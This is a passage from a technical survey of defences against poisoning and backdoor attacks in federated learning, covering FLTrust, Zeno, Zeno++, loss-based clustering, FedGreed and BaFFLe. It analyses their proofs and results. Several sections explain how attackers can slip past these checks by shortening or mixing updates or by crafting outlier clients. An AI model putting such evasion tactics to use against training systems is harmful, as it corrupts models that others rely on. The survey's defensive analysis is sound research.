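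FLTrust therefore lost 6 to 11 points, compared with two in the original CIFAR-10 tests. Its worst result came from an attack that scales updates, even though the rescaling step should cancel any change in length alone. The details of the attack or the implementation probably explain part of the difference. *Cost-TrustFL* also proposes a rival method, which outperformed FLTrust in every column of the comparison.

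In the original tests described so far, the root examples had the same distribution as the clients' combined data. A root dataset skewed towards one class weakens the defence. *FoggyTrust* (2026) also points out that FLTrust may distrust honest clients whose data differ from the root examples.

### What each step contributes

Cao and colleagues repeated the MNIST-0.5 tests with parts of the method changed or removed. The table gives error rates.

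| Version | No attack | Trim attack | Backdoor attack | Attack optimised against FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full FLTrust | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Training on root data alone | 0.21 | – | – | – |
| Server's update joins the average | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| No clipping at zero | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| No rescaling | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Rescaling of long updates only | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

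Training on the 100 root examples alone gave an error of 0.21, about four times that of the full method. A root dataset can therefore be used to tell helpful updates from harmful ones even when it is too small to train a good model. Cao and colleagues tried root datasets of 50 to 500 examples and found that 100 were enough to withstand the attacks and that larger sets helped only a little more.

Removing the clipping raised the error to 0.28 even without an attack. The formula suggests that the cause is the denominator, which is the sum of the scores. Negative scores can bring that sum close to zero or below it. The numerator isn't the problem, because a negative score multiplied by an update that points backwards gives a vector that points forwards. In the worked example, suppose three clients instead of one send (−10, 0). Without clipping, the scores add up to −0.8 and the combined update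 is (−5.8, −0.6). The model then moves backwards, almost six times as far as the server's own update would have moved it forwards. Honest clients with unusual data can also have negative cosines, so this can happen without an attack.

Rescaling matters mainly against the backdoor attack, in which malicious clients multiply their updates by 100. Without rescaling, these updates overwhelmed the average and ruined the model. Shortening long updates was enough to stop this. Lengthening short ones made almost no further difference, so there is little evidence for including that step in the design.

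Including the server's own update in the average raised the error from 0.05 to 0.07 without an attack, and from 0.06 to 0.94 under the optimised attack. Cao and colleagues explain that the root dataset is small, so an update computed from it shouldn't get full weight. That fits the first rise, but it is harder to see why adding one clean update should cause the second.

### What the convergence theorem proves

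Cao and colleagues also give a theorem that bounds the distance between the trained model and the best possible model, $w^*$, for any number of malicious clients. It assumes that the expected loss is strongly convex, which means that the loss curves upwards at no less than some minimum rate $\mu$ in every direction and so has a single lowest point. The gradient may change no faster than a rate $L$. The theorem also assumes that the root dataset and all the clients' datasets come from one distribution, which rules out non-IID data. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the model after $t$ rounds satisfies

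$$\|w^t - w^*\| \le (1-\rho)^t\,\|w^0 - w^*\| + \frac{12\alpha\Delta_1}{\rho}, \qquad \Delta_1 = \sigma_1\sqrt{\frac{2\,(d\ln 6 + \ln(3/\delta))}{|D_0|}}$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters, $|D_0|$ is the number of root examples and $\sigma_1$ describes how much the gradients of single examples vary in any one direction at the best model. If $1-\rho$ lies between 0 and 1, the first term shrinks every round and the second remains as an error floor. The floor contains $\Delta_1$, which grows as $\sqrt{d/|D_0|}$. This is the rate that Zhao and Wan calculated for earlier methods with clean data.

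For a model with 100,000 parameters, $d \ln 6$ is about 179,000, and the other logarithm is only about 4 at 95% confidence. With 100 root examples, the fraction under the square root is about 3,600, so $\Delta_1$ is about $60\sigma_1$. Reducing it to $\sigma_1$ would take about 360,000 root examples. Even the small network that Cao and colleagues trained on MNIST has more than 100,000 parameters, and it worked well with 100 root examples. The bound is far too loose to explain the results, and it doesn't formally apply because neural network losses are not strongly convex.

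There is a more basic problem with the theorem, which affects convex losses too. The rate $\rho$ is

$$\rho = 1 - \left(\sqrt{1-\frac{\mu^2}{4L^2}} + 24\alpha\Delta_2 + 2\alpha L\right)$$

where $\Delta_2$ is another positive sampling error. The proof sets the learning rate to $\alpha = \mu/(2L^2)$, which makes the last term equal to $\mu/L$. But the square root plus $\mu/L$ is greater than 1 for every possible ratio of $\mu$ to $L$. If $\mu$ is half of $L$, for example, they add up to $0.968 + 0.5 = 1.468$, so the first term of the bound grows by at least 47% per round. The condition for convergence never holds, and the theorem puts no limit on the final error.

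The cause is an intermediate step that allows the combined update to differ from the true gradient by up to twice the gradient's length, even with a perfect root dataset. An error that large could completely reverse the update. FLTrust's scores prevent a complete reversal, so a tighter proof is possible, but they still allow a combined update almost at right angles to $g_0$. If every client were malicious, they could produce such an update every round, and the model would make almost no progress. Without further conditions, therefore, no proof could guarantee convergence however many clients are malicious.

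Honest clients do not affect the bound, which depends only on how accurate $g_0$ is. If the server ignored its clients and followed $g_0$, the same proof steps would remove the term $2\alpha L$ and reduce the constant 12 to 4. Training on the root data alone therefore has a better theoretical guarantee than FLTrust, but its error in the MNIST-0.5 test was four times as high.

### Later variants and their guarantees

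Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov (2026), in *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization*, prove a guarantee that doesn't need convexity. Their method also compares clients' gradients with a trusted one, $\nabla f_0$, but it handles length differently. For a client that sends the gradient $u_i$, the score is

$$\theta_i = \langle \nabla f_0, u_i\rangle - \frac{L\gamma}{2}\|u_i\|^2$$

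where $\gamma$ is the step size and $L$ limits how fast the trusted gradient can change. The server ignores clients with scores of zero or less and weights the rest by score, smoothing the weights over successive rounds. The second term penalises long gradients, which makes FLTrust's rescaling unnecessary. The formula comes from a standard inequality for smooth functions. If the score is positive, a step of size $\gamma$ along that client's gradient alone is certain to lower the loss on the trusted data.

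If the vectors in the worked example are gradients and $L\gamma = 0.2$, the honest clients score 0.7 and 0.975. The malicious gradient (6, 8) scores $6 - 10 = -4$, so the server ignores it. If the attacker shortened this gradient to (0.6, 0.8), it would score 0.5 and keep some influence, much as it does under FLTrust.

The guarantee assumes that the trusted gradient is reasonably close to the honest clients' average gradient, $\nabla f$, at every point:

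$$\|\nabla f_0 - \nabla f\|^2 \le \eta_1\|\nabla f\|^2 + \eta_0, \qquad \eta_1 < 1$$

Much of the paper concerns compressing the clients' messages. Let $A_T$ be the average of $\|\nabla f\|^2$ over $T$ rounds. Without compression, the bound simplifies to

$$A_T \le \frac{4M\Delta_0}{(1-\eta_1)\,\beta\gamma\, G\, T} + \frac{2\eta_0}{1-\eta_1} + \frac{2L\gamma\delta_1}{1-\eta_1}$$

where $G$ of the $M$ clients are honest, $\Delta_0$ is how far the trusted loss starts above its lowest possible value, $\beta$ controls the smoothing of the weights and $\delta_1$ reflects how much honest clients' gradients differ. More rounds shrink the first term, although a federation with 10% honest clients needs ten times as many rounds as one with only honest clients. A smaller step size shrinks the third. Neither affects the second term, which depends only on the error of the trusted gradient. With $\eta_0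 = 0.01$ and $\eta_1 = 0.5$, it is 0.04.

This guarantee applies to neural networks, provided that the assumption about the trusted gradient holds, but it only limits the size of the gradient. A small gradient means that training has nearly levelled off, which doesn't by itself imply an accurate model. If the server trained only on its trusted data until $\nabla f_0$ reached zero, the same assumption would limit $\|\nabla f\|^2$ to $\eta_0/(1-\eta_1)$, which is half the second term. The theorem shows that malicious clients can't make things much worse than the root dataset's own error. Like the FLTrust theorem, it does not show that the clients improve on the root dataset.

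BR-DRAG, from Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, corrects updates that disagree with the server's instead of excluding them. It builds on a method for honest clients with non-IID data, which replaces an update $g_i$ with a mixture of itself and a reference direction $r$:

$$v_i = (1-\lambda_i)\,g_i + \lambda_i\frac{\|g_i\|}{\|r\|}\,r, \qquad \lambda_i = c\,(1 - \cos(g_i, r))$$

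The constant $c$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. With $c = 0.5$, an update perpendicular to the reference becomes an equal mixture of the two, and an update that points the opposite way is replaced entirely by the reference direction. BR-DRAG computes the reference from a root dataset and also controls the length of updates.

Unlike FLTrust, BR-DRAG lets an honest client with unusual data contribute something even when its update is at more than 90 degrees to the server's. In their own tests, Xiao and colleagues report better results than FLTrust under heavily skewed client data and high shares of malicious clients, and they prove convergence without assuming convexity. However, the server's direction enters the average wherever clients disagree with it, so BR-DRAG probably depends more than FLTrust on the quality of the root dataset.

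Both variants still compare directions. A server can also apply each update to the model and measure the effect on its trusted examples.

### Clean data left over from earlier training

An operator may not need to collect new data for a root dataset. Many models are trained centrally before clients adapt them to their own data, and the operator can keep some examples from that stage. Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Federated Art Chase*, tried this in an experiment for a summer school held in Paris in October 2026.

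The experiment started with an image network pretrained on a large collection of photographs. The network was then trained centrally on 40,000 sketches in ten classes, such as circles, stars and clouds, and reached 97.5% accuracy on new sketches. Ten simulated clients with 1,015 to 1,890 sketches each continued the training for 50 rounds. Their sketches were non-IID and harder than average for the model. The clients adjusted only the last layer, which holds 12,810 of the network's 970,762 parameters. The server kept 1,000 sketches from the central training stage, 100 per class, as its root dataset.

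Malicious clients altered their data but otherwise trained as instructed. In the label-flipping attack, they relabelled all their circles as doughnuts. In the backdoor attack, they added a small white pattern to the corner of 20% of their sketches and relabelled those as doughnuts. The table shows each attack's success rate, which is the percentage of circles (for label flipping) or of other sketches with the pattern (for the backdoor) that the final model classified as doughnuts.

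| Malicious clients | Label flipping, FedAvg | Label flipping, FLTrust | Backdoor, FedAvg | Backdoor, FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 12.6% | 0.8% | 21.9% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 31.3% | 4.0% |
| 100% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 54.7% | 50.2% |

Label flipping succeeded more often with 30% of the clients malicious than with 50%, because the three malicious clients in the 30% run happened to hold 64% of all the circles, while the five in the 50% run held only 21%. The researchers had chosen the malicious clients separately for each run. When data are non-IID, the number of malicious clients can therefore be a poor guide to the danger.

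FLTrust stopped label flipping when 30% of clients were malicious, and greatly reduced the backdoor's success rate at both 30% and 50%. Accuracy on ordinary sketches was almost the same as FedAvg's when there was no attack, and the extra training on the server lengthened each run by about 6%. With half the clients malicious, however, the backdoor's success rate rose from 3.0% to 4.0% over the last ten rounds, so it might have risen further with longer training.

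FLTrust gave malicious clients lower average scores than honest ones, but it never excluded a client in any round of any run. Honest clients averaged 0.38 to 0.43, which corresponds to angles of about 65 to 67 degrees from the server's update. Malicious clients averaged 0.16 to 0.29, or about 73 to 81 degrees. Even honest updates were therefore far from parallel to the server's, and the gap between the two groups was modest.

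In the backdoor runs, the lower scores reduced the malicious clients' share of the total weight from 34% to 18% when three of the ten clients were malicious, and from 50% to 27% when five were. The success rate fell much more. Perifanis and Pavlidis attribute part of the difference to rescaling, which stops a malicious client's update from being longer than the server's.

When every client was malicious, FLTrust had little effect. Most of the clients' data were still clean, so their updates mostly agreed with the server's and received positive scores. FLTrust scores each update as a whole and can't remove only the harmful part, so that part was included too. In the worked example, an update partly aligned with the server's keeps some of its influence for the same reason.

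Training only the last layer also makes the server's comparison easier. With 12,810 parameters and 1,000 root examples, $\Delta_1$ in the FLTrust theorem is about $7\sigma_1$ instead of $60\sigma_1$. The theorem still gives no guarantee, but the calculation suggests that letting clients change fewer parameters can make the reference more reliable without more clean examples.

Perifanis and Pavlidis ran each configuration once, so small differences between the figures may be due to chance. Their attackers did not try to imitate honest updates or otherwise evade FLTrust. The root dataset came from the same source as the test sketches, which they acknowledge favours the defence. The clients' sketches came from that source too. Clean examples that an operator has left over from the original training data might not be representative if its users differ from the people who supplied that data.

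## Testing each update's loss on trusted data

An update that points in roughly the same direction as the server's own can still make the model worse, for example if it is too large. The server can test for this by applying the update to a copy of the model and measuring whether the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, falls on its trusted examples.

### Zeno's score

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Zeno*, built a defence on this test. Each client sends a gradient $u$, which would move the model from $x$ to $x - \gamma u$, where $\gamma$ is the learning rate. The server gives it the score

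$$\text{Score}(u) = f_r(x) - f_r(x - \gamma u) - \rho\|u\|^2$$

where $f_r$ is the average loss on a few trusted examples. The first two terms give the fall in loss, and the third is a penalty on the gradient's length, with $\rho$ setting its strength. The server sorts the $m$ gradients by score, drops the $b$ lowest and averages the rest. The operator chooses $b$ in advance, and it must be at least $q$, the true number of malicious clients. Otherwise some malicious gradients get into the average whatever their scores. The server draws new trusted examples each round after the gradients have arrived, so an attacker can't tailor a gradient to them.

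Suppose a model has two parameters and currently stands at (1, 0). The trusted loss is the square of the first parameter, so the trusted examples don't test the second one at all. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.01$, three clients score as follows:

| Client | Gradient | Fall in loss | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest A | (2, 1) | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Honest B | (3, −1) | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
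| Malicious | (3, 10) | 0.51 | 1.09 | −0.58 |

With $b = 1$, the server drops the malicious gradient and averages the other two, which moves the model to (0.75, 0). Without the penalty, the malicious client would tie for first place and the server would drop honest A instead. The attacker can respond by shortening its gradient to (3, 2), which scores 0.38. The server then drops honest A despite the penalty, but the malicious gradient moves the second parameter by only 0.05, compared with 0.45 for the original gradient without the penalty.

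### What the guarantee covers

Xie and colleagues prove a convergence result that needs neither a convex loss nor an honest majority. After $T$ rounds, the average squared length of the true gradient is at most a term that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$ plus

$$\frac{2(b-q+1)(m-q)V}{(m-b)^2}$$

where $V$ is the largest variance that honest gradients may have. This second term doesn't shrink with more rounds. With 20 clients, eight of them malicious, it is about $0.17V$ if the operator sets $b = 8$ and about $1.9V$ if the operator sets $b = 12$. Overestimating the number of malicious clients is therefore costly, because the server throws away honest gradients.

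Xie and colleagues conclude that one trusted example per round is enough in theory, because the bound doesn't depend on the number of examples. That conclusion doesn't hold in general. Their proof averages over the trusted examples as if they were independent of the gradients the server selects, but the server uses those same examples to select the gradients.

Suppose, for example, that the model is a single number, the loss is half the squared distance to an example, and the examples are −1 or 1 with equal probability. The best model is 0, and the model is already there. An honest client with plenty of data proposes no change, while a malicious client proposes a move to 1.9. If the server has one trusted example and it is 1, the malicious proposal is closer to it (0.9 away instead of 1) and scores better if the penalty is small. The attacker therefore succeeds half the time without knowing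 which example the server will draw. With 100 trusted examples, it would succeed only if their average exceeded 0.95, which practically never happens.

The experiments used CIFAR-10, 20 clients and four trusted images per round. Zeno performed about as well as Krum when eight clients flipped labels, and much better than Krum, the median and the plain mean when 12 did. When 12 clients all sent the same reversed gradient, Zeno was the only rule that avoided divergence. Zeno still worked against eight label-flipping clients with only one trusted image per round, but none of these attacks was designed to exploit the small sample.

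Training with Zeno also made reasonable progress when clients held non-IID data, but the server in that test had access to the entire training set. That setup fits volunteer computing, where a coordinator hands out the data, but not federated learning.

### Clients that respond at different times

Zeno's server waits for every client before it ranks the gradients. In asynchronous training, the server changes the model as soon as any client responds, so it has nothing to rank. *Zeno++* (2019), by the same three researchers, uses a fixed threshold instead. The server keeps a gradient $v$ computed on trusted data, rescales each incoming gradient to the length of $v$, and accepts the result, $g$, if

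$$\gamma\langle v, g\rangle - \rho\|g\|^2 \ge -\gamma\epsilon$$

The first term approximates the fall in loss for a small step, so the server doesn't have to measure the loss for every gradient. The constant $\epsilon$ makes the test more lenient. The server also saves work by recomputing $v$ only occasionally, after every ten updates in the experiments.

Since $g$ and $v$ have the same length, the condition reduces to a limit on the angle $\theta$ between them:

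$$\cos\theta \ge \frac{\rho}{\gamma} - \frac{\epsilon}{\|v\|^2}$$

This makes it a pass-or-fail version of FLTrust's cosine score. With the settings in the experiments ($\gamma = 0.1$, $\rho = 0.002$, $\epsilon = 0.1$) and a trusted gradient of length 1, the server accepts gradients up to about 95 degrees from the trusted one. If the trusted gradient is shorter than about 0.31, every gradient passes, even one pointing the opposite way, although the rescaling keeps the step short.

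The convergence theorem for Zeno++ sets no limit on the number of malicious clients, but its conditions are hard to meet. It guarantees a vanishing error only as the learning rate $\gamma$ approaches zero, and it requires $\rho$ to shrink no faster than $\sqrt{\gamma}$. The ratio $\rho/\gamma$ then grows without bound, and because no cosine can exceed 1, the server would eventually reject every gradient.

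In tests on CIFAR-10 with ten clients and 2,500 trusted images, Zeno++ made reasonable progress even when eight clients multiplied their gradients by −10. It did much better than training on the trusted images alone, but it rejected about half of the honest gradients. Kardam, an earlier defence for asynchronous training, rejected nearly 99% of honest gradients.

### Comparing the model with and without each update

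A server can also measure how much each update changes the combined model's error rate or loss. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, tried this against their own attacks, which push the combined model in the opposite direction from the one it would otherwise take. For each client, the server computes a model $A$ with that client's update and a model $B$ without it. Error-rate-based rejection (ERR) uses the difference between the two models' error rates on a small validation set, $E_A - E_B$, and loss-function-based rejection (LFR) uses the difference between their losses, $L_A - L_B$. The server removes the $c$ clients with the largest differences, where $c$ is an assumed upper limit on the number of malicious clients, and aggregates the rest. A third version, Union, removes every client that either test would remove.

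The test used 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, a simple linear classifier for MNIST and a validation set of 100 images. Without an attack, the error was 0.14 for Krum, 0.12 for the trimmed mean and 0.13 for the median. The table shows the errors under two attacks, one designed against Krum and the other against the trimmed mean.

| Aggregation rule | Attack designed against | No rejection | ERR | LFR | Union |
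|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | Krum | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Krum | Trimmed mean | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Trimmed mean | Krum | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Trimmed mean | Trimmed mean | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Median | Krum | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Median | Trimmed mean | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

In nine of the 18 combinations, the error was higher with rejection than without it. Fang and colleagues explain that the server may have removed honest updates. But LFR completely canceled the trimmed-mean attack for two of the rules. It generally did at least as well as ERR, perhaps because an error rate measured on 100 images can only change in steps of 0.01, while the loss can change by smaller amounts.

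The failure with Krum probably comes largely from leaving out one client at a time. The attack on Krum makes the malicious updates nearly identical. If the server leaves one out, Krum can select another, so the model barely changes and each malicious client appears harmless. Zeno avoids this problem because it tests each update by itself.

### Splitting clients into two groups by loss

Zeno, ERR and LFR all need an assumed number of malicious clients. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) estimates that number from the losses. Every client trains the current model and returns it to the server. The server computes each returned model's average loss on its trusted dataset, then splits the losses into two groups with 2-means clustering. The plain average of the models in the low-loss group becomes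 the new shared model.

The 2-means algorithm starts with one centre at the lowest loss and another at the highest. It assigns every loss to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. If five clients have losses of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 1.8 and 2.2, the first three form one group and the last two the other. The centres move to 0.5 and 2.0. No client changes group, so the algorithm stops and the server averages the first three clients' models.

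The experiments had ten clients, all of which took part in every round, with IID data from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10. Training lasted 50 rounds, and five clients turned malicious at round 15. They reversed the order of the labels, reversed the sign of their updates or added random noise to them. The table gives the average percentage accuracy from round 15 onwards over three runs. Multi-Krum is a version of Krum that averages several updates instead of selecting one.

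| Aggregation rule | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, label flipping | CIFAR-10, reversed signs | CIFAR-10, noise | MNIST, label flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-based clustering | 67.0 | 64.9 | 65.5 | 64.9 | 98.4 |
| FedAvg | 67.3 | 31.8 | 1.9 | 12.2 | 36.7 |
| Median | 66.4 | 33.2 | 2.3 | 14.2 | 41.3 |
| Krum | 60.3 | 60.2 | 59.2 | 59.0 | 48.7 |
| Multi-Krum | 66.6 | 65.1 | 65.5 | 65.4 | 49.8 |

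The clustering method lost at most about two percentage points of accuracy under any attack. But on CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum did just as well without trusted data, although the researchers had given it the true number of malicious clients. The clustering method's clear advantage over Multi-Krum was under label flipping on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, where the accuracies were 88.7% and 43.1%.

None of the rules in the comparison uses trusted data, so the results don't show whether clustering losses works better than FLTrust or Zeno. The trusted dataset was also large, with 5,000 images on CIFAR-10, as many as each client had. FLTrust usually had 100.

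### Is one honest client enough?

Kritharakis and colleagues claim that their method needs only two honest participants, the server and one client. Their argument assumes that the server's measured loss $f_S$ is within $\delta$ of the true loss $f$ for every possible model. Suppose the server keeps only the one model with the lowest measured loss. That loss is no higher than any honest client's, so the new shared model $x_{t+1}$ satisfies

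$$f(x_{t+1}) \le \frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}} f(x_i) + 2\delta$$

where $x_i$ is the model that client $i$ returns and $N_t$ is the number of honest clients. The malicious models don't appear in the bound. The server may still select one of them, but only if it does at least as well on the trusted data as every honest model.

The actual method, however, averages a whole group of clients' models, and attackers can influence which clients are in the group. Suppose five honest clients have losses of about 0.5, four malicious clients have losses of 5, and a fifth malicious client sends a model with a loss of 100. Because 0.5 and 5 are much closer to each other than to 100, 2-means puts the first nine clients together, and the server averages four bad models with the five good ones. The experiments didn't test this, because all the malicious clients in a run used the same attack.

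In the follow-up paper *FedGreed*, Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues (2025) state that the clustering method's theoretical guarantee requires a known lower limit on the number of honest clients. The server could presumably use that number to cap the size of the low-loss group, much as $b$ does in Zeno, but the operator would then need the kind of information the method was meant to do without.

The paper on clustering also overstates how fast $\delta$ shrinks. It gives a rate of $1/M$, where $M$ is the number of trusted examples. But for any one model, $f_S$ is an average of $M$ independent losses, so its typical error is $\sigma/\sqrt{M}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the loss on single examples. The largest error over all models can't be smaller than that. With $\sigma = 1$ and 5,000 examples, the typical error is about 0.014, whereas $1/M$ is 0.0002.

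*Adaptive Newton Method for Empirical Risk Minimization to Statistical Accuracy* (2016), one of the works they cite for the rate, gives $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the classical bound for $n$ examples and $1/n$ only under stronger conditions. Faster rates usually describe how far a trained model's loss is from the best possible, which is a different quantity. The argument for keeping one model still holds at the slower rate, but reducing $\delta$ to a tenth takes 100 times as many trusted examples instead of ten times. Once honest clients improve the model by less than $2\delta$ per round, the inequality no longer guarantees any progress.

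### Honest clients with unusual data

Unless all the losses are equal, 2-means produces two groups even when nobody is attacking. Excluding one group does little harm with IID data, because any few clients' data is representative of the rest. In the CIFAR-10 test without an attack, accuracy was 67.0%, compared with 67.3% for FedAvg. With non-IID data, the server could exclude the same honest clients every round. If eight hospitals have losses of 0.50 and two that treat a rare disease have losses of 0.55, the algorithm drops those two, however small the gap. Kritharakis and colleagues left non-IID data to future work.

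FedGreed addresses part of this problem by choosing the group's size more carefully. The server sorts the clients' models by loss and starts with the one with the lowest loss. It then keeps adding the next model to the average as long as this lowers the loss on the trusted data, so it can keep every client if each one helps. The tests again used ten clients, but with non-IID data. The table shows average accuracy on CIFAR-10 after the attack began, in per cent. Without an attack, accuracy was about 65% with mildly skewed data and 50% with strongly skewed data.

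| Attack and skew | 3 malicious | 5 malicious | 8 malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping, mild | 63.2 | 61.6 | 52.5 |
| Label flipping, strong | 43.5 | 37.6 | 17.4 |
| Noise, mild | 63.4 | 61.6 | 32.8 |
| Noise, strong | 10.2 | 10.1 | 10.2 |

With strongly skewed data, three noisy clients reduced the model to random guessing, or 10% accuracy. The researchers explain that an honest client with very skewed data may barely lower the server's loss, so a noisy model can score about as well. On Fashion-MNIST with the same skew and three noisy clients, FedGreed reached 19.4% accuracy and Multi-Krum 79.8%. Multi-Krum was again given the true number of malicious clients, but the result shows that a server can do worse by relying on trusted data than by comparing updates with each other.

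The server can be more lenient and reject only updates that do far worse than others in the same round. *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening* (Shrestha and Joshi, 2026) measures how each update changes accuracy on 1,000 trusted MNIST images. The server rejects an update if its effect on accuracy is extremely far below the round's median, or if its direction and length differ too much from those of the other updates. When 10 of the 50 clients flipped labels, this method kept 90% of honest updates and rejected 96% of malicious ones under moderate skew. Under severe skew, those figures fell to 77% and 89%.

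Final accuracy under severe skew was 95.3%. A version that gave suspicious clients less weight but rejected none reached 96.4%, so excluding clients didn't improve the model in this test. The method also needs the median client in each round to be representative, so it again depends on an honest majority.

*Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (2026) proposes using the server's dataset both to train the model and to filter updates. It combines these with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the updates, so protection doesn't depend on the filter alone.

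### Why clean examples do not reveal a backdoor

A clean trusted dataset contains no inputs that carry a backdoor's trigger. In the example for Zeno, the second parameter could matter only for such inputs. The shortened malicious gradient (3, 2) lowered the trusted loss as much as the better of the two honest gradients, and it displaced the other honest gradient. Adding more clean examples to the trusted dataset would not change this.

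Accuracy on clean inputs is no better a guide. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (2025) reports one test on non-IID Fashion-MNIST data in which FedAvg and Bulyan, a rule that combines Krum-style selection with trimming, both produced models with 87.2% accuracy. But the attack succeeded 18.4% of the time against FedAvg and 81.0% against Bulyan.

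A loss test can still stop a crude backdoor attack whose updates are so large that they damage the model's overall performance. An attacker can evade the test by training on clean examples alongside the triggered ones and keeping the updates small. Fang and colleagues mention an earlier method, tRONI, that measures a training example's effect only on the prediction the attacker wants to change. A server could test updates the same way, but the operator would need to know which inputs the attacker is targeting.

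## Using trusted clients as references and as testers

Clients hold data that the server lacks, so an operator who trusts some of them can check updates against that data without collecting it. A trusted client can supply the reference update. FLTrust, for example, would work the same way if the server's update $g_0$ came from a trusted hospital's records instead of a root dataset. A trusted client can also test each new model on its private data and report only the result, or give the server a few samples to check against.

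A trusted client could even act as the server for a while, collecting and screening the other clients' updates. This is the riskiest role, because the client might be able to reconstruct other people's data from their updates, and an attacker who controlled it could replace the model with any other. Splitting the job reduces that risk but requires trust in more machines. *DP2Guard* (2025) divides aggregation between two servers that must not collude. It also adds a blockchain, a record kept jointly by several machines, more than two-thirds of which must be honest.

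Testing reveals much less, because a tester can answer with a single yes or no. Most published designs therefore use clients as testers.

### A panel that votes on each round

Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), in *BaFFLe*, let randomly chosen clients vote on each new model. They trust no particular client, only that most members of each panel are honest. The panel tests the combined model and never sees individual updates. The method therefore works with secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates. Each round has five steps:

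1. The server combines the updates into a candidate model and draws ten clients at random. It sends them the candidate and the last 21 accepted models.
2. Each client runs the models on its own labelled data. For every class, it records the share of its examples that belong to the class but that the model gets wrong, and the share that the model wrongly assigns to the class. Ten classes give 20 error rates per model.
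3. The client subtracts the error rates of each model from those of the one before. This gives 20 past changes and one new change.
4. It measures how isolated the new change is from its nearest neighbours among the past ones, using a standard score called the local outlier factor. It votes to reject the candidate if the score is above the average for the five most recent accepted changes.
5. If at least $q$ clients vote to reject, the server discards the candidate and returns to the last accepted model.

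The method looks for side effects of a backdoor. Suppose the error rate on cars usually changes by less than half a percentage point per round, but the candidate raises it by four percentage points. The panel can object even if none of its members has a picture that would trigger the backdoor.

The experiments used CIFAR-10 with 100 clients and FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset, with 3,550. On CIFAR-10, one malicious client tried to make the model classify cars in front of a striped background as birds. On FEMNIST, it tried to make the model mistake one whole class for another. No panel member held examples of the backdoor. With $q = 5$, the panels detected every poisoned update on both datasets. They wrongly rejected 2 to 3% of clean rounds on CIFAR-10 and none on FEMNIST. When the server ran the same test alone on its own data, it also detected every attack, but it wrongly rejected 11 to 19%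 of clean rounds on CIFAR-10.

The perfect detection rate is based on at most 15 poisoned updates per setting, three in each of five runs. It also depends on how many past changes the clients compare. When they compared ten instead of 20, the panels missed every attack on FEMNIST. When they compared 30, the panels missed 20% to 60% of attacks on CIFAR-10, depending on how the researchers divided the data between the server and the clients.

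Andreina and colleagues also tried an attacker who adjusts each update until it passes the test on the attacker's own data. Panels missed 11% of these updates in one of three data splits and none in the other two, while the server alone missed a third of them in two of the three splits. The attacker can't see the panel's data, so it's hard for them to predict how the panel will vote.

### The odds of a bad panel

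Panel members can lie to hide a backdoor or to block a sound model. To prevent blocking, $q$ must be larger than the number of malicious members, but it must also be low enough for the honest members to reach it without their help. Honest members don't always notice an attack. In the worst case among the adjusted updates, about half of the ten missed it. If a share $\rho$ of honest members misjudge the model, Andreina and colleagues estimate that a panel of $n$ can tolerate $n_M$ malicious members as long as

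$$n_M < \frac{(1-\rho)\,n}{2-\rho}$$

With $n = 10$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the limit is 3.3, so they put the maximum at three malicious members. That leaves almost no margin. The other seven members would cast three or four votes against a backdoor on average, but $q$ must be at least four to stop the three malicious members from blocking sound models. With two malicious members, the eight honest ones would cast about four votes, and a $q$ of three or four would usually work.

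The table shows how often a random panel of ten would contain too many malicious members, assuming a large population of clients.

| Malicious share of all clients | Four or more on the panel | Six or more on the panel | Six or more at least once in 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3% | 0.01% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 12% | 0.6% | 47% |
| 40% | 62% | 17% | Over 99.9% |

With $q = 5$, six malicious members can always hide a backdoor, because only four honest members remain. If 20% of clients are malicious, at least six would be drawn in only 0.6% of rounds, but training can last for hundreds of rounds and a backdoor may need only one. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) deals with the same difficulty in choosing which clients contribute updates, and its convergence proof assumes that the number of malicious clients drawn stays below a limit in every round.

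Larger panels help when well under half of clients are malicious. With 25 members, the chance of a malicious majority falls to 0.04% if 20% of clients are malicious, but it is still 15% if 40% are. Random panels therefore suit a phone app in which an attacker controls less than 1% of devices, since even at 1%, a panel of ten would include four or more malicious members only about twice in a million draws. They are less suitable where anyone can register many fake clients.

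### Rejecting updates instead of whole rounds

BaFFLe discards every client's work when one update spoils the combined model. If 20% of clients are malicious and ten contribute to each round, 89% of rounds include at least one malicious client. An attacker could then nearly stop training by poisoning every update it can, even if the panel never made a mistake.

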